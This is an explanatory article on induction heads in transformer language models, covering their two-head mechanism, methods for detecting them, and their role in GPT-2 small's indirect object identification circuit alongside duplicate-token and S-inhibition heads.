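# Induction heads as parts of larger circuits in language models

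## What is an induction head, and what does it mean for one to be part of a circuit?

Induction heads are parts of a transformer language model that continue repeated patterns. When the current word has already occurred in the text, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the model's score for whatever came next there. After "A B … A", it raises the score for B. This works for any A and B, even in sequences of words that no one has put together before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which B having followed A once suggests that it may follow it again.

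They were working at the AI company Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained network from its weights and internal activity, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Their models had at most two layers. In a follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues from the same group tracked 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early in training, just as the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text jumped. Olsson and her colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of that ability. In the smallest models, they supported this by showing that removing heads reduced the ability, but they described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

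### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split can be arbitrary. For example, Elhage et al. note that "Ralph" is one token after a space but otherwise two, "R" and "alph". At every position the model predicts the next token.

The model first turns each token into a vector using a matrix called the embedding. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to it, the final vector is the initial vector plus everything the layers added. A layer can write into some directions of this space (a subspace), and a much later layer can read from the same directions without the layers in between having changed them. The vector at one position can therefore carry information about tokens elsewhere in the text, which induction depends on.

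Each layer contains attention heads followed by an MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on circuits, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. L5H5 denotes layer 5, head 5, both counted from zero.

A head does two separable things. It decides where to attend, and it decides what to write from there. For the first, it computes a query vector at the current position i and a key vector at every position j up to and including i, and scores each pair by their dot product:

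score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

Here x_i is the residual stream at position i, and W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model learned in training. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j) that sum to one. This part of the head is its QK circuit. The other part, the OV circuit, takes what stands at the attended positions, transforms it and adds it at the current one:

output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) · W_O W_V x_j

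Elhage and colleagues stress that researchers can study the two parts separately. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of what it attends to. If the OV circuit raises the score of the same token the head attends to, the head copies that token.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) through a non-linear function, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but the 2021 analysis left them out because its authors had made little progress in understanding them.

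After the last layer, a final LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and a matrix called the unembedding turns it into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can work out how much any one head contributed to a logit. The final LayerNorm complicates this somewhat, because how much it rescales one head's contribution depends on what every other component wrote.

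### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

After the tokens "lamp seven river lamp", induction predicts "seven". An ordinary model with a single attention layer has no good way to make this prediction, because the vector that the layer reads at each position holds only the token and its position. A head at the second "lamp" can find the first "lamp", but nothing in the vector for "seven" marks it as the token that came after "lamp". Elhage et al. found that heads in one-layer models use a cruder method, attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, given the general statistics of language, and copying those.

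Two heads in different layers solve the problem. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes the identity of that previous token into the residual stream.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Does it match the query "lamp"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | nothing useful (no token comes before) | no |
| 2 | seven | "the preceding token is lamp" | yes |
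| 3 | river | "the preceding token is seven" | no |
| 4 | lamp | "the preceding token is river" | no |

In the later layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, "lamp". It forms its keys from the directions the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 2 encodes "lamp", although the token there is "seven". The query matches this key, and the softmax puts most of the attention on position 2. The OV circuit then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "seven". If the current token has not occurred earlier in the text, no key matches, and the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

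The induction head cannot work without the earlier head. This kind of dependence goes by the name of key composition, or K-composition, because one head's output enters the keys of another. (Heads can also compose through queries or through values.) The algebra is short. Write t_i for the token at position i as a vector with a single 1 in it, W_E for the embedding, and W_OV,prev for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. The residual stream at position j then contains the term W_OV,prev W_E t_{j−1}. Put that into the score formula as the key, with the plain embedding W_E t_i as the query, and one term of the attention score is

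t_iᵀ · W · t_{j−1}, where W = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_OV,prev W_E

W is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For induction, it has to give high values where the two tokens are the same. Elhage et al. checked this using the eigenvalues of W. These should be mostly positive if the matrix matches tokens with themselves, whereas a random matrix has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. For every induction head in their two-layer model, the eigenvalues of both W and the OV circuit were predominantly positive. They did not regard the statistic as proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens.

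A change of architecture gives better evidence that the shifted key is what one-layer models are missing. Olsson and colleagues built models in which every key is a learned mixture of the current position's key and the previous position's key, so the shift is built in. One-layer models of this type showed the sudden improvement during training that ordinary one-layer models never show.

Induction circuits in real models can involve more than two heads. Correcting a software bug that affected one diagram in the 2021 analysis revealed that two of the induction heads also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they could match on more than one word of context. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied two-layer models that learn to label images from examples in the context, and found three previous-token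 heads feeding several induction heads in a many-to-many pattern.

GPT-2 may also use a second route. Olsson and her co-authors report evidence that an earlier head in GPT-2 attends from the current token to its previous occurrences and copies their position into the residual stream at the current token. In the example, it would write "position 1" at position 4. The induction head uses that to form a query for the next position, and so attends to position 2. A head that attends to earlier occurrences of the same token is called a duplicate-token head, and here it composes with the induction head through the query. This route needs position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 adds at the embedding but the models that Anthropic trained for its study did not.

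### Two tests on random tokens

Working out a mechanism from the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson et al. defined induction heads by their behavior. An induction head is any head that shows two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help.

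Prefix matching has a simple score. Take a random sequence of length L and repeat it once. Position L+j then holds the same token as position j, and the token that followed it the first time stands at position 1+j. The induction score of a head is its average attention between these positions:

induction score = (1/L) · Σ A(L+j, 1+j), summed over j from 1 to L

In "lamp seven river lamp", L is 3 and the one relevant entry is the attention from position 4 to position 2. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions scores between 0.02 and 0.04 when L is 25. Olsson et al. used a variant in which a special start token is followed by four copies of a block of 25 random tokens, and they averaged over ten such sequences.

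A head's copying can be scored from −1 to 1 by passing its output through the unembedding and measuring how much of the increase in logits goes to the attended token compared with the other tokens in the sample.

A head has to pass both tests to count as an induction head, because copying alone is common. In the one-layer model that Elhage et al. examined, 10 of 12 heads copied to a significant degree, yet one-layer models have no induction heads. Heads also pass the tests to varying degrees. Olsson et al. found that the scores separated heads more sharply in small models than in large ones, so the choice of cutoff is more open to judgment in the larger models people use.

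### Circuits and the tools for finding them

The previous-token head and the induction head together form a small circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) gives the definition that much of the later work follows. In this definition, the model is a graph whose nodes are its components, such as attention heads, neurons and embeddings, and whose edges are the connections through which one component affects another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. For "lamp seven river lamp", the subgraph runs from the embeddings to the previous-token head, then into the keys of the induction head, and on to the logits. To claim that a subgraph is responsible, researchers have to intervene on the model, and they have a few standard ways to do it.

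The bluntest method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what breaks. Setting the output to zero is the obvious way to do this, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Mean-ablating the induction head over many random sequences, for instance, should remove the push towards "seven" but keep anything the head writes on every sequence. The reference set determines what information is removed. Wang and colleagues were studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where one name occurs twice. Averaging over such sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, so they averaged over sentences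 with three different names.

Ablation shows that induction heads matter in models far larger than GPT-2 small. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova report that removing even a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B cut performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random guessing. An ablation that has little effect is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues studied image-labelling models with eight heads in the second layer. Accuracy stayed at about 98% when the strongest induction head was removed, and also when that head was kept and the other seven were removed. Someone who had only removed heads one at a time might have concluded that none of them did much.

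Ablation also doesn't separate a head's direct effect from its indirect effect. The direct effect is what the head adds to the logits without going through another attention head. The indirect effect is how it changes the logits by changing what later heads do. In "lamp seven river lamp", the previous-token head need not directly raise the logit for "seven", because its role is to provide the information that determines where the induction head attends. Singh et al. separated the two effects in their models by removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while leaving the second layer's computation unchanged. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training, almost everything the first layer contributed went through the second.

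Path patching isolates a single connection. Wang and her co-authors run the model on one prompt, but replace what one head sends to a chosen set of receivers with what it would have sent on a different prompt. The replaced signal may pass through MLP layers but not through other attention heads, and everything after the receivers runs as normal. Suppose the second prompt is "desk seven river lamp". On that prompt the previous-token head writes "desk" at position 2. If this is patched into only the induction head's keys, the head should lose its match and the logit of "seven" should fall. If it does, that connection carries the effect. If the logit hardly moves, the induction head must be getting its information from somewhere else, such as the position-based route in GPT-2.

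The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist introduced another tool, the logit lens, which reads a model's activations without changing them. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the model stopped there. If we apply it to the last position of "lamp seven river lamp" after each layer, "seven" should climb the ranking at the layer that contains the induction head. Researchers use the same projection on the output of a single head to see which tokens it promotes. The numbers are approximate because of the final LayerNorm. Wang and her co-authors note that their projections were not properly scaled, though more careful approximations gave similar results. The lens also only picks up information that is already in the form of a next-token prediction. It would miss what a previous-token head passes to an induction head, because that information is written in directions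 that have little effect on the unembedding's output.

A high score on repeated random tokens shows where a head attends and which token it promotes, but not which later components use its output, or for what. This limitation matters more in deeper models. In the small attention-only models, Olsson and her co-authors found the induction heads in the last layer, where their output goes only to the logits. In models of 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads form in the first half of the layers, and every later head and MLP layer can read their output. When Wang and her co-authors traced the sentence about Mary and John through GPT-2 small, they found induction heads "used in unexpected ways", supplying later heads with information about the repeated name.

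## What do induction heads do when GPT-2 picks the indirect object?

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because the model has to pick out the person who receives the drink. They wanted a task in ordinary English that a short procedure can solve. Here the procedure is to collect the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

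Work on this circuit labels several positions in the prompt. IO is the indirect object, "Mary". S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, "John". S1+1 is the token after S1, "went". END is the last token of the prompt, "to", where the model has to produce the name.

Wang et al. made the prompts by filling 15 templates with names, places and objects, chosen randomly from 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Every name, place and object is a single token, so that positions line up across prompts. Each template has two versions, one with the indirect object first ("Mary and John … John") and one with the subject first ("John and Mary … John"). A model that always chose the first name, or always the second, would fail on one version.

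The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object. The indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%, because about half of the probability went to words other than the two names. The logit difference ignores those words, so it measures how strongly the model favors one name over the other, not how likely it is to predict a name at all.

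### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

The circuit Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain positions, and the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | S1+1 → S1 | Marks "went" as following "John" |
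| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L3H0, and more weakly L0H10 | S2 → S1 | Finds the earlier "John" directly |
| Induction | L5H5, L6H9, and more weakly L5H8, L5H9 | S2 → S1+1 | Finds the earlier "John" through the word after it |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | END → S2 | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | END → IO | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | L10H7, L11H10 | END → names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
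| Backup name-mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | END → names (varies by head) | Takes over once the name movers are gone |

The 2022 analysis of the IOI circuit covers a 2019 model with roughly 100 million parameters, but researchers still use it as a reference case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how models seem to repair themselves after an ablation, uses the published circuit as an independent test of its method because each head's role was established before the study began.

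### From the first "John" to "Mary"

The induction branch starts at "went", where L2H2 and L4H11 attend to the previous token, "John", and write its identity into the residual stream. At the second "John", L5H5 and L6H9 form a query from the current token. This query matches the key at "went", so the two heads attend there. Up to this point, the mechanism is the one that continues "lamp seven river lamp" with "seven".

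In ordinary induction, the head would now raise the logit of "went" as the next word. That doesn't help with the task, because "went" is the wrong word and the prediction is made at the wrong position. The induction heads write at the second "John", but the model has to choose the name four tokens later, at "to". What a head writes at one position reaches another only if a later head attends to that position and moves the information. L5H5 and L6H9 presumably still raise the logit of "went" somewhat, but this can directly affect only the prediction of the word after "John".

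The S-inhibition heads attend from "to" back to the second "John" and read the residual stream there, including what the induction heads have added, through their value matrices. They write the result into the stream at "to", and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 form their queries from that stream. These queries make a name mover attend less to either "John" and more to "Mary". Its OV circuit copies whatever name it attends to, so the logit of "Mary" goes up.

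Writing the two steps as formulas makes it clearer what travels along this path. Let M_ind be the OV matrix of the induction head and M_inh that of the S-inhibition head. Leaving out LayerNorm and the other positions that each head attends to:

induction head adds at S2: A(S2, S1+1) · M_ind x_{S1+1}

S-inhibition head adds at END: A(END, S2) · M_inh x_{S2}

The stream x_{S2} contains the first term, so the S-inhibition head's output contains

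A(END, S2) · A(S2, S1+1) · M_inh M_ind x_{S1+1}

The vector at the end is the residual stream at "went". It holds the word "went", its position, and whatever earlier layers have written there, including that "John" came just before. The two matrices determine which of these reach the name movers.

The identity of the word "went" is irrelevant to choosing between Mary and John. The useful facts are whether the induction heads found a match and where. They find one only if the current name has occurred before, so in a prompt with three different names, no key matches the last name. The location of a match depends on where "John" first appeared. According to Wang and colleagues, the later heads use the output both as a sign that the name is a repeat and as a pointer to its first occurrence. In their later experiments, the pointer mattered more than the name itself.

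This role differs from the one that gave induction heads their name. On "lamp seven river lamp", an induction head contributes by copying the token it attends to, "seven". In the IOI circuit, the same head attends in the same way, but its contribution depends on a later head using other information from its output. L5H5's scores on random tokens are enough to predict that it attends to "went", but they give no reason to expect that this helps the model predict "Mary".

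### Tracing the circuit back from the logits

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, asking at each stage which earlier heads mattered. They used path patching, taking the replacement signals from sentences with three random, unrelated names. They then measured the change in the average logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large fall means the original signal carried information the task needs.

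The first receiver was the output, and only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on it. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference substantially, while patching the two negative heads raised it. On average, the first three heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

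The team checked whether these heads copy names in general by taking the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP layer, passing it through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and looking at which tokens scored highest. For all three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test skips the attention step, so it supports the copying claim independently of the attention patterns.

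An earlier head could influence a later head through its queries, keys or values. The name movers seem to use their values for plain copying, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that the keys at that position probably hold little information about the task. The researchers therefore patched the queries at END. This seems a sensible reason to start with the queries, but they did not test the other two inputs in the same way. Four heads, the S-inhibition heads, stood out. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

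On average, the S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention (0.51) on the second "John". Their output also carries information about the position of the first "John", which they don't attend to directly, so some other head must have brought that information to the second "John". Patching the values that the S-inhibition heads read there revealed four heads with a significant effect. Two of them, the duplicate-token heads, attend to the first "John". The other two, the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9, attend to "went".

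An attention pattern alone doesn't show that a head is doing induction. If L5H5 and L6H9 work by induction, their keys should depend on previous-token heads, so Wang and colleagues patched those keys at "went". Two heads, L4H11 and L2H2, had a clear effect, and both attend mainly to the previous token.

They also patched the queries of the induction heads at the second "John" and found no significant effect. So on IOI prompts, the heads show no sign of using the position-based route that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2. They appear to use the standard route, through the keys.

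Finally, Wang et al. tested the same heads outside the indirect-object task, on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. L4H11 and L2H2 had the highest previous-token scores in the model, and L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five heads with the highest induction scores. L5H5 and L6H9 were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token, but this is a looser criterion because several name movers also raise that logit on repeated text.

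The evidence for the induction branch is fairly good for these prompts. Causal tests support each link, and the heads behave as expected on unrelated text. The main weakness is that the researchers kept only the heads with the largest effects at each stage of the search, so they could easily have missed a head whose contribution was small or masked by another head.

The two weaker induction heads, L5H8 and L5H9, stood out only when the team patched the S-inhibition heads' keys, not their values. The keys influence how strongly the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The two heads' attention patterns are also less clear. L5H8 attends to "went" more than to any other token except the first one in the prompt, but with a weight below 0.1. L5H9 spreads its attention over "went" and tokens before the subject. Wang et al. call them fuzzy induction heads and suggest that they amplify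 the position signal from the other heads, but this remains a hypothesis.

### How much the induction heads contribute

Wang and colleagues also measured what the circuit loses without particular heads. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, then mean-ablated sets of heads within it. They put one head back to see how much it restored.

| Heads missing from the circuit | Logit difference | After restoring one head |
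|---|---|---|
| L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 (all induction heads) | 0.97 | 2.12 with L5H5; 1.46 with L6H9 |
| L2H2, L4H11 (both previous-token heads) | 1.31 | 2.28 with L4H11; 1.75 with L2H2 |
| L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 (all S-inhibition heads) | 0.24 | between 0.43 (L7H3) and 1.01 (L8H10) |
| L5H9 and both negative heads | 3.33 | 4.07 with L5H9 |
| L5H8 and both negative heads | 3.83 | 4.07 with L5H8 |

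These figures need to be compared with the value for the intact circuit, and the paper contains two. The list of knockouts implies 2.62, the value before the first name mover is removed. The main text puts the circuit at 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. The better comparison is 2.62, because it comes from the same set of measurements as the table.

Removing all four induction heads lowers the logit difference by about 63% from its baseline of 2.62. The circuit still prefers the right name on average, at odds of about 2.6 to 1, so something else must also mark "John" as a repeat. The duplicate-token heads are the obvious candidates. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference far more, as expected if information from both groups of heads has to pass through them.

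L5H5 matters most. Restoring it alone adds 1.15, compared with 0.49 for L6H9. These gains total 1.64, almost exactly the difference between 0.97 and 2.62. If the heads' effects were additive, that would leave almost nothing for L5H8 and L5H9, but they may not be, because later heads respond to what earlier heads write.

The researchers measured the effects of L5H8 and L5H9 after removing both negative heads, which by itself raises the logit difference to 4.07. In that setting, removing L5H9 lowers the difference by 0.74 and removing L5H8 lowers it by 0.24. L5H9 therefore looks more important than L6H9, but its effect in the intact circuit could be considerably smaller, because the negative heads lower the logits of names and may offset part of any change further upstream.

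The setups differed because the test was meant to make sure that the circuit contained no unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers had to find at least one set of removals under which that head made a difference. Removing the rest of the head's class was enough in most cases, but some heads needed a more careful choice. The test can therefore show that a head can make a difference, but it is a poor basis for ranking heads tested under different sets of removals.

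The previous-token heads offer a rough check on the proposed mechanism. If L5H5 and L6H9 depended entirely on them, removing L2H2 and L4H11 should hurt about as much as removing the induction heads. The results are close, at 1.31 and 0.97 respectively. The gap suggests that the induction heads contribute a little even without a proper signal in their keys, perhaps because the fuzzy ones never relied on it much. L4H11 is the more important previous-token head, and *Talking Heads* (2024), a study of how layers communicate in language models, later used its connection to L5H5 as an example of key composition.

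All these values describe the circuit with the rest of the model switched off. In the full model, other heads can compensate for a missing one, so separate tests are needed to check whether removing a head has the same effect in the circuit and in the full model.

### Why is L5H1 missing?

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, selected the top three induction heads of GPT-2 small by the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues. From highest to lowest, they were L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9. L5H5 and L6H9 are the two main induction heads of the IOI circuit, but L5H1 is not in the circuit, although it scored highest.

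Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) offer a likely reason in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to know why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and can often label one by looking at the texts in which it is active. For example, one feature from a small two-layer model is active where induction would predict "board" next.

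Kissane et al. trained such autoencoders on the joined-up outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the matrix W_O. The direction d_i of feature i therefore splits into one slice per head, d_{i,k} for head k, and the relative length of the slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

share of head k in feature i = ‖d_{i,k}‖ / Σ_j ‖d_{i,j}‖

For L5H1 and L5H5, they looked at the ten features with the largest share. The features of L5H1 tended to be active only where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. On "A B C … A B", such a head predicts C. The features of L5H5 mostly needed a match of just one token. Ten features are few, and sorting them by theme is a matter of judgment, so Kissane and colleagues went on to test the idea in ways that don't involve the autoencoder:

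- On random tokens with a repeated stretch of controlled length, the induction score of L5H1 was below 0.3 when one token matched and rose to more than 0.7 with longer matches. L5H5 was already at about 0.7 with short ones.
- In real text with a longer match, they replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, so that only one token still matched. The average induction score of L5H1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of L5H5 stayed at 0.43.
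- The amount that L5H1 directly adds to the logit of the correct next token also rises sharply with the length of the match. For L5H5 it changes little.
- In a random sample of training text, whenever L5H1 attended strongly to something other than the first token, it was mostly continuing a longer match. L5H5 was mostly continuing a match of one token.

IOI prompts offer only a short match, the subject's repeated name, because the tokens before its two mentions differ. In the example, "and" comes before the first "John" and a comma before the second. The preceding tokens also differ in all 15 templates, in both versions. L5H1 should therefore hardly attend to "went".

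The same finding explains why L5H1 ranks first. When a sequence of 100 random tokens repeats, the first token of the second copy has a match of length one, the next has a match of length two, and so on. Almost the entire score therefore comes from long matches, where L5H1 works best. This makes a score on repeated random tokens a poor guide to how a head will behave when a single name recurs in a sentence. The kind of text used for the score can also vary. In 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal for interpretability research, published a tool for browsing attention heads whose induction score measures the same attention pattern. According to its description, the original prefix score used synthetic sequences.

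L5H1 may be missing from the IOI circuit because the matches are too short, but this is an inference from these results. Kissane and colleagues do not draw it, although they study both L5H1 and the IOI circuit in the same paper. It may not be the full explanation, because L5H8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on "went" and is still in the circuit, so weak attention doesn't necessarily exclude a head. What a head writes, and whether the S-inhibition heads can read it, may also matter.

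The explanation predicts that L5H1 will attend strongly from the second "John" to "went" in "When Mary and my friend John went to the store, my friend John gave a drink to", where three tokens match instead of one. This would be easy to check. If patching the head's output also lowered the logit difference, that would show that the head can contribute to the task and that the matches in the original templates were too short for it to do so. If the head attended to "went" but patching made no difference, the cause would have to be its OV circuit or what the later heads read.

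Like L5H1, L7H10 is absent from the circuit, although Kissane and colleagues labelled it an induction head after inspecting all 144 heads. Its depth partly explains why. Two of the four S-inhibition heads, L7H3 and L7H9, are in the same layer and cannot read its output because heads in one layer run in parallel. Only the other two, L8H6 and L8H10, come late enough to use it. A head can therefore be good at induction and still have no role in a larger circuit, because it must also make the right kind of match and come before the heads that would use its output.

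### Checks that the IOI study omitted

Wang and colleagues list several checks they did not have time to run. For the induction heads, these include the weight-level tests that Elhage and colleagues had used on their two-layer model. The tests would show from the parameters whether L5H5 and L6H9 copy tokens and whether their keys read what the previous-token heads write. Without them, the evidence for the mechanism consists of patching results, attention patterns and behavior on random tokens. For the duplicate-token heads, Wang and colleagues would have wanted to check that the QK circuit matches a token with itself and that the OV circuit copies information about position.

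A bigger gap concerns the step that makes this circuit unusual. "Interpretability in the Wild" shows that later heads use the induction heads' output as a position signal, but does not investigate how. In terms of the formula above, nobody had yet established which part of the residual stream at "went" survives the two matrices. Candidates include the position embedding, the output of the previous-token heads, and anything else the first layers wrote about the surrounding words. The paper also does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend from "to" to the second "John".

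The circuit includes no MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the others at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". Path patching does not rule out a role for MLP layers in the induction branch, because it lets a signal pass through the ones between sender and receiver. L5H5's output at the second "John" goes through at least two MLP layers before an S-inhibition head reads it, and the 2022 experiments do not show what those layers do to it.

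## How do induction heads and duplicate-token heads divide the work?

At the second "John", two groups of heads in GPT-2 small detect that the name has already occurred. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" (S2 → S1), while induction heads attend to the word after it, "went" (S2 → S1+1). Both groups provide input to the S-inhibition heads.

A duplicate-token head works in a single step. It only needs a QK circuit that gives a token a high score against itself, so it can work in the first layer, where the only inputs are the embeddings. L0H1 and L0H10 are in that layer, and L3H0 is in layer 3. The induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so they come later, in layers 5 and 6.

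Wang and colleagues checked the duplicate-token heads on the same repeated sequences of 100 random tokens as the induction heads. The duplicate score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the same token in the first:

duplicate score = (1/100) · Σ A(100+j, j), summed over j from 1 to 100

L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three heads with the highest duplicate scores. L0H10's score did not stand out, which is one reason to call it fuzzy. On web text it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it also attends to the earlier occurrence.

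### Neither group is a spare

The knockout tests on the isolated circuit give a first idea of how much each group matters.

| Duplicate-token heads present | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All three | 2.62 |
| None | 0.60 |
| Only L0H1 | 1.90 |
| Only L0H10 | 1.66 |
| Only L3H0 | 1.05 |

The circuit loses 77% of its logit difference without the three duplicate-token heads and 63% without the induction heads. It evidently needs both groups to reach its normal performance, although with only one of them it still gives the right name a higher logit on average.

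The three duplicate-token heads have partly overlapping functions. Restoring them one at a time gains 1.30, 1.06 and 0.45, a total of 2.81, but removing all three together loses only 2.02.

The pattern between the two groups is the opposite, and they seem to reinforce each other. Without the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference is 0.24, which we can take as a rough floor. The duplicate-token heads alone raise it by 0.73, to 0.97, and the induction heads alone raise it by 0.36, to 0.60. Together they raise it by 2.38, more than twice the sum of their separate gains.

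One possible reason is that the S-inhibition heads multiply how strongly they attend to the second "John" by what they read there. L0H1, L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9 affect what they read, through the values, while L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 help them attend, through the keys. The induction heads and the duplicate-token heads each include some of both kinds, so removing either group weakens both factors. This is a guess from how the heads are connected, and the layer-0 heads could also matter by changing what the MLP layers pass on. Wang and colleagues also found that L0H1 and L3H0 have the reverse effect through the keys, slightly working against the right answer, which complicates this explanation.

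### Which name, or where it stood?

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers with a token signal, which would keep them from attending to "John" wherever it occurs, or with a position signal, which would keep them from attending to the place where the repeated name first appeared, whatever name is there. On an ordinary prompt, both signals lead to the same choice.

To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered prompts and inserted the output of all four S-inhibition heads into a run on the original prompt. They altered the prompts by replacing the names with random ones, swapping the first two names, and making the indirect object the repeated name. Combining these changes gave six datasets, one of which leaves both signals unchanged. The table shows the datasets for an original prompt of the form "Mary and John … John".

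| S-inhibition output taken from | Position signal | Token signal | Fitted logit difference | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul | original | random | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | original | inverted | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | inverted | original | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul | inverted | random | −2.31 | −1.96 |
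| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.30 | −3.16 |

The fitted values come from a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. In the last row both are −1, so the formula gives −2.31 − 0.99 = −3.30, against a measured −3.16. Changing only four heads' outputs, with the same prompt, makes the model predict "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it predicted "Mary" over "John" before.

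The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal, so the model follows position when the two conflict, as in the third and fourth rows. Every measured value is slightly higher than the fitted one, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of that size would improve the fit and would represent a small preference for the indirect object that doesn't depend on either signal. This constant is close to the 0.24 that remained in the isolated circuit without the S-inhibition heads, though that may be a coincidence.

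The same method shows that the position signal comes largely from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from prompts with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching from prompts with different names in the same places produced less than 8% of that fall.

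So the two groups supply nearly all of the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads probably don't need them to supply the name, because they attend to the second "John" and can read the name from the residual stream there. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the duplicate-token heads as writing both the position and the identity of the repeated name. They may write both, since a head that attends to the first "John" can copy the name. But the under-8% result suggests that on these prompts, the copy adds little to the name information already in the stream.

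The 88% comes from patching the two groups together, so it doesn't show whether the groups send the same position signal or different parts of it.

### How a first-layer head can measure distance

"Position" here could mean where the first "John" appears in the text, how far it is from the second, or which name comes first, because inverting the signal changes all three.

Wang and colleagues ruled out absolute position by patching in the S-inhibition heads' output from prompts with longer openings. The longer openings moved every name to a later position but kept the distance between the two "Johns" the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They expected the signal to be mostly the relative position of the two mentions. The result fits this, but the order of the names also stayed the same, so the result fits other explanations equally well.

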